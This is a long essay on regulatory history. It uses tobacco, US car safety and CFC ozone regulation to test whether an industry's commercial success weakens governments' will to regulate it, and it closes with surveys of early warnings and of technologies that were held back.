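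Interviewers who know a patient's diagnosis may press harder for a history of smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because some patients the interviewers believed had lung cancer turned out not to have it. Those patients had smoked about as much as the comparison group. A sceptic could still argue that some unknown trait made people both smoke and fall ill. Doll and Hill therefore wrote to British doctors in 1951, recorded how much they smoked and followed them over time. By 1954 the heavier smokers were dying of lung cancer at a higher rate.

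In 1954 only 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, while 31 per cent said it was not and 26 per cent did not know.

### The Frank Statement and organised doubt

In December 1953, after Wynder and his colleagues had produced tumours in mice by painting tar on their skin, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful, and accepted a responsibility for people's health above every other consideration. They also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund scientists studying the question.

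The committee funded real research, but much of it had little to do with whether cigarettes caused cancer. The research helped the companies mainly by letting them keep saying that the matter was under investigation. Unlike Kehoe with lead, the cigarette companies faced many independent scientists, so they worked to prolong the controversy. Critics later saw the same method in the oil industry's response to climate research.

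Tobacco company papers that emerged through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s show what some staff believed. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1963 that the company was selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1969 someone at the same company wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022) describes how a federal court drew on such documents in 2006 when it ruled that the largest companies had repeatedly broken the racketeering law. The judgment ran to 1,682 pages and identified 145 acts of racketeering. The companies appealed for eleven years before they began publishing the corrections the court had ordered.

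This kind of deception could persuade even legislators with no tobacco farms, factories or tax revenue to protect, so its success is not evidence of economic dependence. If doubt about the harm of smoking had been the only thing holding Congress back, firm rules should have come soon after 11 January 1964, when Surgeon General Luther Terry published a committee's finding that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer.

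### Warning labels and exemptions

Congress responded to Terry's report within eighteen months, but partly to stop other regulators from going further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, had proposed compulsory warnings on packs and in advertisements. The law that Congress passed in 1965 required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It barred every state and federal agency from requiring any other health statement on packs, and ruled out compulsory warnings in advertisements until July 1969. Congress's declared aims were to inform the public and, as far as that allowed, to protect "commerce and the national economy". LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, an annotated copy of the Supreme Court's later judgment on cigarettes, traces this law and those that followed.

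As the 1969 deadline approached, the Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette commercials on radio and television, and the FTC wanted a warning that named cancer, heart disease and emphysema. Congress agreed to the broadcast ban but strengthened the label only slightly, extended the bar on other labels indefinitely and made the FTC wait until 1971 to act on advertising. The broadcast ban was less of a defeat for the industry than it appears, because the companies had offered to stop advertising on air. Since 1967, stations that carried cigarette commercials had also had to give time to anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared along with the commercials.

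Congress also left tobacco out of the general safety laws of the 1970s, including those on drugs of abuse, consumer products and toxic chemicals. An older law on hazardous substances still seemed to allow regulation, so public health doctors asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate cigarettes that yielded more than 21 milligrams of tar. The commission said it had no power to do so, but a district court disagreed. Congress removed that power in 1976, before the commission could act.

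By then, uncertainty about the health risks was no longer a good explanation for weak regulation, because legislators had the Surgeon General's conclusions when they voted for mild wording and exemptions. Fear of provoking addicted voters does not explain the 1976 law very well either, since a limit on tar would not have taken cigarettes away from anyone. The declared aim of protecting commerce is the most direct evidence in the tobacco case that economic importance shaped a rule.

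### FDA v. Brown & Williamson

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had always said that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. In 1996 it changed its position, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Its new rule left cigarettes on the market but prohibited sales to people under 18, required shops to check the ID of buyers under 27, restricted vending machines and confined most print advertising to plain black text. The FDA had found that 82 per cent of adult smokers had their first cigarette before 18, and it hoped to prevent addiction at the start.

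Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued the FDA in North Carolina, the leading tobacco state. The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (21 March 2000). The food and drug law requires a reasonable assurance that a device is safe, and the FDA had itself found that tobacco was unsafe and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned for the majority that if the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them. She concluded that the law could not cover cigarettes, because Congress clearly did not want a ban.

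The FDA had tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that a ban would itself be dangerous. It said that millions of addicted people might suffer severe withdrawal, that the health system might be unable to treat them all, and that a black market would probably sell them something more harmful. The majority did not accept this reading of the word "safe".

O'Connor cited tobacco's economic importance at several points in her argument. To show that Congress wanted cigarettes to stay on sale, she quoted a statute that called tobacco marketing "one of the greatest basic industries of the United States". She then quoted the 1965 policy of protecting commerce. She ended by arguing that Congress would not have left a decision of such "economic and political significance" to an agency without saying so plainly. Courts have since developed this last point into the major questions doctrine. Under this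 doctrine, an industry's size can itself be a legal obstacle to regulation, because judges expect a regulator to have clearer authority when the industry is larger.

The finding about "basic industries" is weaker evidence than it looks. Congress wrote it in February 1938, twelve years before the cancer studies, to justify quotas on how much tobacco farmers could sell, and repealed it in October 2004, as GovInfo's *Title 7—Agriculture* records. O'Connor treated the six tobacco and health laws since 1965 as more important, and would probably have reached the same result without the farm law. The judgment is good evidence that Congress had repeatedly chosen to protect the tobacco trade, but it can't show why individual members voted as they did. The judges also did not try to measure how much a rule would reduce jobs or revenue.

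Four justices dissented and read the same history differently. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for them, thought the statute's plain words covered nicotine and gave the FDA a choice of remedies. Using invented numbers, he argued that if unregulated smoking killed four people in a thousand, regulated smoking killed one, and a ban with a black market killed two, no sensible health law would insist on the ban. He also noted that Congress had failed to pass both bills giving the FDA authority over tobacco and bills taking that authority away, and concluded that it "could not muster the votes" for either.

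### Lawsuits, the 1998 settlement and the 2009 Act

For forty years the companies defeated nearly every smoker who sued them. They argued that smokers had chosen the risk, and after 1965 they could point to the warning on the pack, which public health campaigners had wanted. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the 1969 law blocked some claims that the companies should have warned people better.

In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the state was seeking to recover its own costs, it was hard for the companies to use the defence that smokers had chosen to smoke. Other states followed, and in November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 of them. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters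 in advertising, close their joint research council and publish internal documents. Lawyers who sue social media firms have since borrowed from the states' campaign.

The settlement also gave the states a reason to keep the companies solvent, because the annual payments depend partly on how many cigarettes the companies sell. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and attorneys general from many states that had sued the industry a few years earlier asked for a smaller bond.

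Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. The agency can set standards for what cigarettes contain, but the Act forbids it to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris supported the bill, while its main rivals opposed it, complaining that limits on advertising would protect the market leader. This split fits Stigler's view of regulation better than most of this history does.

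### Campaign money and farm votes

Members of Congress who voted with the tobacco industry tended to have received more money from it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids examined two votes in the House of Representatives in 2000 on funding a federal lawsuit against the industry. The 166 members who sided with the companies both times had received an average of $11,075 from tobacco political action committees, the funds through which companies give to candidates. The 171 who voted for the lawsuit both times had received an average of $1,379.

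That comparison cannot show that the money bought the votes, because a company has good reason to give to candidates who already agree with it. A member who dislikes regulation in general will tend to vote against tobacco rules and attract tobacco donations, even if the donations change nothing. Wright's *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000* (2017) found that members' views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than its contributions did. Luke and Krauss's *Where there's smoke there's money* (2004) found that in the Congress of 1999 and 2000, Republicans voted for the industry more than three times as often as Democrats, but the link between money and votes was stronger among Democrats. One possible reason is that Democrats were under less party pressure to side with the industry, so money could matter more. Another is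 that Democrats from tobacco districts would tend both to receive the industry's donations and to vote for it.

Farm states had less power than their reputation suggests. In most of the votes Wright studied, members from tobacco districts were too few to protect the price support that growers depended on, let alone decide cigarette taxes. In 2004 Congress ended the quota system and bought the growers out. Production of burley, one of the main types of leaf, then fell by nearly half as many family farms left the business, according to Raysor (2008). Congress passed the FDA Act in 2009. The buyout may have made the act easier to pass by reducing the number of farmers with something to lose, though the timing alone does not prove it.

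These studies count votes, so they can miss lobbying that stops a bill before anyone votes on it. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a review of the industry's methods around the world, describes friendships, shared lawyers and officials who later took industry jobs, which donation records don't show. In Indonesia, tobacco firms worked with farmers, local governments and ministries. According to *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*, the firms kept the country out of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. In 2009, a clause describing tobacco as addictive disappeared from a health bill after parliament had passed it but before the president signed it.

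The tobacco industry's political donations have also failed to protect it. Tobacco companies, processors and growers gave state politicians more than $15.2 million over three election cycles after the settlement (O'Connell, *Big Tobacco in the States*, 2005). States still went on to pass smoking bans and tax increases (National Institute on Money in State Politics, *Tough Times for Tobacco*, 2007).

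### Tobacco taxes and New Zealand's repeal

The US federal government relied little on tobacco revenue, and its reliance shrank over time. Tobacco taxes supplied an average of 2.4 per cent of federal revenue in the 1950s and 0.3 per cent in recent years, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Fiscal Facts* (2023). Congress kept the tax at eight cents a pack from 1951 until it doubled the rate for 1983. By then inflation had cut the tax's value by more than 70 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Excise Taxes on Tobacco Products*. A government eager for tobacco revenue would not have let that happen, so the freeze looks more like a favour to the industry and its customers.

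Finance and health officials can also agree on raising tobacco taxes, because many smokers keep buying when the price goes up. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Taxes on production and imports* shows that federal tobacco revenue doubled from $2.5 billion in 1982 to $5.0 billion in 1983, and again from $8.0 billion in 2008 to $16.3 billion in 2009, both times after a large tax increase. The officials' interests conflict when a government wants people to stop smoking altogether.

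In 2022, New Zealand's parliament passed a law that would have banned sales of smoked tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards, removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes and sharply reduced the number of shops selling them. A new coalition government announced in November 2023 that it would repeal these measures, and did so in February 2024, before they had taken effect. Nicola Willis, the incoming finance minister, said that the law had a significant effect on the government's books, "with about a billion dollars there". RNZ's *Smokefree law changes a 'completely backwards step'* (2023) reports that her National Party had planned to pay for tax cuts with a tax on foreign property buyers, but lost that option in the coalition talks. Canty and Hefler (2023), in *Thank you for smoking*, accused the government of financing tax cuts from tobacco.

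Ministers seldom describe the revenue motive so openly. The University of Queensland's *Who pays the price for New Zealand's tobacco backflip?* estimated that the law would cost $10.3 billion in lost tobacco tax by 2040, but would save people US$22.4 billion that they would otherwise have spent on tobacco.

Yet revenue was probably not the only cause of the repeal, and perhaps not the main one. National had declined to support the law in 2022, before it had this gap to fill, according to The Daily Aus' *New Zealand government to repeal world-first smoking laws*. Repeal was not in National's election platform. Filter's *New Zealand Splits Opinion by Scrapping Smoking Ban* recounts that two smaller parties, the libertarian ACT and the populist New Zealand First, pressed for it. The money made it easier for National to agree. Only about 8 per cent of adults smoked daily by then, but the heavy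 taxes on them, meant to discourage smoking, had helped give the state a financial reason not to end it.

The United Kingdom has kept a similar ban. The Conservative government proposed it in 2023, and it became law under Labour in April 2026. Partridge (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the country's directors of public health in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even once they are adults (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024, updated November 2026). A month before that date, the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health was still counting down to the ban in *New year, new smokefree future*. Whether later governments will keep and enforce it is unknown.

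Britain taxes cigarettes heavily too, so dependence on revenue did not decide the outcome by itself. One important difference is how quickly the measures would affect smokers. The British law lets existing adult smokers keep buying ordinary cigarettes, so the treasury will lose its tobacco revenue over decades. New Zealand's limit on nicotine would have affected every smoker within a few years.

### Addiction as a rival explanation

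Addiction gives people a reason to resist a ban whether or not anyone makes money from the product. In 1964 the US health secretary, Anthony Celebrezze, urged Congress not to put cigarettes under the food and drug law because that might outlaw them. He did not think Americans would accept a ban after their experience with alcohol prohibition. His argument would have applied to a much less profitable drug with the same number of users.

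Addiction is a convincing explanation for the absence of a ban, but a less convincing one for the mild labels or the exemption from product safety law. It is also hard to separate completely from commercial success, because addiction kept customers buying, which sustained the profits, and the companies' advertising recruited new smokers. A generational ban avoids much of the problem of addiction because most of the people it applies to have not started smoking.

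Smoking still fell, from 42 per cent of American adults in the mid-1960s to about 9 per cent in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The rate had already halved by 2009, when the FDA gained its powers over tobacco. Health warnings, higher prices and local bans on smoking indoors all helped, so the public had some protection despite weak political will in Congress. That weak will probably slowed the decline and so led to many more deaths.

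### Answers to the five questions

1. The industry was enormous at the first serious warning in 1950, and its size cannot have been a product of the delay that followed.
2. A binding national rule on health took fifteen years, if a one-line caution counts. Rules on the product itself took until 2009. The strong form of the claim fails here, but the weak form does much better than it did with lead.
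3. Manufacturers led the resistance, with help from growers, retailers and advertisers. Finance ministers and state attorneys general joined in when their own budgets were at risk.
4. Smokers had no good substitute for decades. The companies sold filter and "light" cigarettes as if they were safer, nicotine gum reached American pharmacies only in 1984, and e-cigarettes came more than twenty years later. Some firms now have other nicotine products to sell. Philip Morris International's head in Britain, Nixon (2026), in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, called the new law a step forward.
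5. State lawsuits did the most to break the resistance, because they forced out the documents and made the companies pay without waiting for Congress. By the time Congress acted, smokers were a minority of about one adult in five, the growers had taken their buyout and the largest manufacturer had changed sides.

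## Cars and ozone-damaging chemicals, 1965 to 1990

The best evidence against the claim comes from two industries that governments regulated while they were large and profitable. The United States passed a federal car safety law ten months after a book attacked American car makers' designs, and just after General Motors had earned more in a year than any company before it. Governments agreed on a treaty to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans, thirteen years after two chemists suggested that CFCs could damage the ozone layer and before anyone had proved it. These cases show that commercial success does not always prevent quick regulation. It may still tend to weaken political will, because the car makers spent the next two decades delaying the rules that followed, and because fast cases like these may be unusual.

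### The car safety law of 1966

US factories built about 11 million cars, trucks and buses in 1965. Makers of vehicles and parts employed some 840,000 people, about 1.4 per cent of non-farm employees, and dealers, garages and suppliers of steel and rubber employed many more. GM's sales of $20.7 billion equalled nearly 3 per cent of US GDP. This overstates GM's share of output, because the sales figure includes the value of parts bought from other firms.

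Nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Crash researchers had known since the 1940s and 1950s that many injuries come from a second collision, when people hit the steering column or dashboard or are thrown from the car. A House subcommittee began hearings on car safety in 1956. Carmakers blamed bad driving, and for ten years Congress set no general standards for car design.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that manufacturers knew how to build safer cars but chose to spend the money on styling. GM hired private detectives, who followed him and questioned his friends about his politics and sex life. Reporters exposed the investigation in March 1966, and on 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee.

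The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed the Senate 76 to 0 in June and the House 371 to 0 in August. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on 9 September. The act required the federal government to set compulsory safety standards for new cars, and the first standards applied to cars built from January 1968.

Johnson had sent Congress a safety bill on 2 March, a week before GM admitted to the investigation, so the scandal did not start this process. But his bill only allowed the government to set standards, and Congress made them compulsory. The manufacturers stopped opposing federal standards that spring, concentrated on the details, and kept criminal penalties out of the law. This fits the pattern Peltzman described, in which an industry fails to prevent regulation but wins concessions on its details.

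The law also threatened little that people depended on. Drivers could still buy cars, workers still built them, and every manufacturer had to meet the same standards, so none lost customers to a rival selling cheaper, more dangerous cars. A rule can therefore put few jobs at risk even in an industry that employs many people.

### Slipping deadlines and the airbag

Later rules required more of the car makers, and governments found it much harder to keep them strict. The Clean Air Act of 1970, which the Senate first passed by 73 votes to 0, required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides a year later. In 1973 the EPA postponed the deadlines by a year, after a court told it to reconsider. Congress extended them in 1974, during the energy crisis, and the EPA did so again in 1975. By the summer of 1977, the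 companies were about to start building 1978 models that would break the law. The car workers' union joined them in asking for relief, and Congress rewrote the schedule that August.

The hydrocarbon limit finally took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. The 1981 limit for nitrogen oxides was two and a half times as high as Congress had originally planned. Economic dependence is a good explanation for the delays and the weaker limit. Under the original plan, factories would have had to stop, which threatened workers far more than seat belt requirements did. Even so, the final limits were strict enough that car makers needed catalytic converters.

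Airbags took longer. The government first proposed requiring automatic crash protection, which works without the driver doing anything, in 1969. Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company complained about safety rules to President Richard Nixon in April 1971, and later that year the transport department postponed the requirement. The government issued a new rule in 1977, but Ronald Reagan's administration cancelled it in 1981. Insurance companies, which paid for the injuries, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court found that the government had not adequately justified the cancellation, and remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. Manufacturers had to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars by the 1990 model year, and airbags in all of them by the 1998 model year.

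Some of this delay had nothing to do with profits. Engineers had real doubts about early airbags, and in the 1990s airbags did kill some children and small adults. Drivers also disliked being forced to change their habits for safety, and companies did not need to pay them to object. Most 1974 models would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, and so many owners complained that Congress banned the requirement within about a year.

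### CFCs and the spray can

CFCs came from the same laboratories as leaded gasoline. Thomas Midgley helped develop them for GM around 1930 as a nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerant. DuPont sold them as Freon, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam and to clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air*, a history of the company's strategy (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997).

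CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom and is free to attack another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules this way, and ozone absorbs the ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer.

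In 1975, a DuPont spokesman said that businesses relying on CFCs were worth more than $8 billion a year and supported 200,000 American jobs. The company asked for two or three years to settle the science, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. But Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a history hostile to the company, quotes its chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" that July.

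Customers turned against CFCs before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and a dozen state legislatures considered bills. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts that in 1978 the federal government banned all non-essential use of CFCs as propellants. The ban came only four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, but aerosols were the easiest part of the CFC market to give up, since hairspray and deodorant work just as well with a pump or another propellant.

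American producers also lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban. It left them with too many factories, so they could not raise CFC prices faster than inflation for more than a decade. European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. In this case, an early, partial rule made the next rule easier by shrinking the profits that the next rule would threaten.

### The lull of the early 1980s

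In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend CFC controls to refrigeration, foam and other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the plan. Maxwell and Briscoe think the lobby was hardly needed. The public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent.

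Doubt about the harm and a change of government can explain most of the lull, so it is weak evidence about economic dependence. It is more useful as evidence about substitutes. DuPont had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete. When the threat of regulation faded, DuPont stopped funding the research.

Some threat of regulation remained. In 1977 Congress had authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public, so the agency could act without first proving harm. In 1980 it formally found that CFCs from refrigeration and other uses were a danger. When it failed to act, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production by 1986. According to the NRDC's own account, *Clean Air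 Warrior*, the settlement gave the administration a reason to want a treaty, because otherwise American companies would face controls that their foreign competitors did not.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. Nobody had predicted the collapse, which began only when chlorine over Antarctica passed two parts per billion, after tripling from its natural level without any visible effect. It went unnoticed in American and Japanese satellite data because the software rejected such low readings as errors.

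People who studied or took part in the negotiations disagree about the ozone hole's effect as a focusing event. Maxwell and Briscoe believe it broke the political deadlock by giving the media and the public a frightening image while scientists were still arguing about the cause. The chief US negotiator, Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. It did not fit the models the negotiators relied on. These accounts are compatible if the hole helped put ozone back on the agenda but had little effect on the terms of the treaty. The hole may also get too much credit, since the court settlement would have forced the EPA to decide at about the same time anyway.

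The European Community's twelve countries were the main opponents of controls. Company executives sat on official delegations, and Benedick's team found an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Britain stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had discovered the ozone hole, and American chemical companies paid for it instead. European and American officials had the same scientific reports, and neither side had a cheap replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, but European companies still had a large aerosol business to protect. This comparison supports the weak form of the claim better than anything in the history of car safety. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the aerosol business, because the United States also had a stronger law and an environmental group suing to enforce it.

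Opposition also came from inside the Reagan administration, where some officials tried late in the talks to reverse the US position. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The idea met with ridicule, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998.

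The expected benefits far exceeded the costs. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated that controls like those in the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion up to 2075 and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The cost figure is the low end of a range, but tripling it would barely change the comparison. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. This large expected gain greatly helped the negotiators, and those who later worked on climate treaties had no such advantage. The final analysis came out nearly a year after the signing, so although it shows that the treaty was a good bargain, it can't show why governments agreed to it.

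Critics worried about people who owned equipment that ran on CFCs. Shortly before US production ended, Lieberman pointed out in *The High Cost of Cool* that Americans owned more than $100 billion worth of such air conditioners and refrigeration equipment, and complained that officials had scarcely considered the effect on consumers. But CFCs made up a small part of the price of a new refrigerator, so even an expensive replacement chemical changed that price very little. Owners of existing equipment cared more about having time to switch than about the price of the chemical, and the schedule gave them some time.

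### Did DuPont expect to profit?

In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would accept international controls, and DuPont then publicly did the same. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, counts the treaty among the clearest examples of business influence on environmental negotiations, because the chemical companies first opposed it and later helped it succeed.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed sides largely because it expected to make money. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with poor margins, while the replacements were likely to sell for five to ten times as much. Making the replacements would take difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars, so few competitors could follow. But no customer would pay the higher price while CFCs were on sale, and only governments could take CFCs off the market. DuPont also had a head start. According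 to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, in 1980 it had patented a process for making HFC-134a, which became the leading alternative.

DuPont seems to have changed its position because it feared regulation, and the prospect of selling substitutes made regulation much easier to accept. Expected profit can't be the whole explanation, because the same opportunity existed in the early 1980s, when DuPont abandoned its research and lobbied against controls. By 1986, regulation had become more likely. DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first, and a treaty would bind the Europeans as well. Even then, DuPont wanted twenty or thirty years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

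In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and other research had by then tied the Antarctic hole to CFCs. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effect during that week. Maxwell and Briscoe give this little weight, since the company had been planning around substitutes for two years. But in 1987 DuPont had still maintained that the science did not justify an immediate cut, so the new findings probably led it to stop sooner.

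The profits were smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining customers, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to make boards that didn't need cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set limits on some of the replacements. DuPont may still have expected to profit in 1986, but these results suggest that a company can support a rule in its own interest and then lose control of what the rule becomes.

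Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995. Benedick says industry found solutions sooner and much more cheaply than anyone had predicted. The ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026).

### What the fast cases have in common

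| Question | US cars | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the industry at the first serious warning? | Already among the country's largest, both at the hearings of 1956 and when Nader's book came out in 1965 | More than $8 billion a year and 200,000 US jobs, by the industry's own count in 1975 |
| How long did a binding rule take? | Ten months for the safety law after Nader's book, or ten years after the first hearings; about twenty years for automatic crash protection | Four years for US spray cans; thirteen years for a treaty covering other uses |
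| Who resisted? | Manufacturers; the car workers' union on emissions; drivers on compulsory belts | Producers and industrial users until 1986; European companies and governments for longer |
| Did a substitute exist? | Yes, a safer car from the same manufacturer | Yes for spray cans; for cooling, only expensive ones that DuPont hoped to sell |
| What broke the resistance? | A president's bill, strengthened by the scandal over GM's detectives | The threat of US rules, the ozone hole and DuPont's change of side |

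Both industries suffered a sudden embarrassment or alarm, and in both cases a substitute let people keep nearly everything they valued. Division within industry mattered a great deal for CFCs but less for cars, because the manufacturers were mostly united in 1966, though insurers later did much to save the airbag rule.

The history of leaded gasoline suggests that division among companies may be the most important of these factors. The deaths at Bayway and the available substitutes were not enough to end the additive's use in 1925, when the companies behind it were united and no federal agency could stop them. An event that draws attention to a problem seems to have more effect when a powerful company sees a way to gain.

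Regulation also helps produce substitutes, so a regulator who waits for a good one may wait a long time. DuPont dropped its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of controls receded. Four months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, several hundred industry representatives attended a Washington trade fair for substitutes, and AT&T announced a cleaning fluid made from citrus fruit.

### Surveys of early warnings

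Picking two fast cases is no better a method than picking two slow ones. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the first volume, reports that the gap between a credible warning and effective action was often years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. For example, British factory inspectors described the dangers of asbestos in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999.

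The editors blame short-term economic and political pressures in several cases, including asbestos, sulphur dioxide and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. In other cases, the information never reached decision-makers, or nobody looked for it. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986, but researchers did not start testing whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. The collection is therefore evidence that economic dependence is a common cause of delay, but not the only one.

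The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* cannot show how common long delays are, because its first volume includes only cases in which early warnings existed and governments took no preventive action. It also acknowledges that most of its chapter writers had taken part in the disputes and held strong views. The collection includes CFCs as a case of ignorance, because for decades before 1974 nobody imagined that they could harm the ozone layer. Although CFCs were regulated long after they were first sold, their regulation was one of the fastest successes in environmental law when measured from the first warning.

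A fair sample would also include warnings that turned out to be wrong. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary regulation and received none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and interviews with experts. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk did not exist.

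Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US agriculture department encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to cause as much damage as it had the year before.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a rare nerve disease.
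- In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- US regulators were slow to allow producers to irradiate food to kill germs.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases in which critics had looked at only one of several risks.

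Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of this study because its criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The objection has some force. The study counts only proven false alarms and leaves out unsettled cases, so the total was bound to be low. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the count would rise from four to more than thirty. The 88 cases also came largely from lists made by people who thought regulation excessive, so four in 88 measures how well their complaints stood up rather than how often regulators make mistakes.

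A more basic limitation of both surveys is that neither set out to compare large industries with small ones, so they can't properly test the claim about commercial success. The false alarms also provide little evidence, because only saccharin involved a rule against a product that was already selling widely. That case does fit the weak form of the claim. The Food and Drug Administration wanted to ban saccharin, but it was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and millions of dieters and diabetics used it. After a public outcry, Congress blocked the ban and settled for the label. The users turned out to be right about the risk, so dependence on a product sometimes prevents a bad rule.

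### Technologies held back before they had a market

If commercial success weakens political will, restraint should be easier before a technology succeeds commercially. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three case studies by the research group AI Impacts of valuable technologies that people declined to pursue or pursued slowly.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, about a thousand times the cost. Climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. Research papers on it were rare until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, published one. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

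In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Korzekwa thinks officials had little reason to take the risk, since the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong and rarely notices when they delay a benefit.

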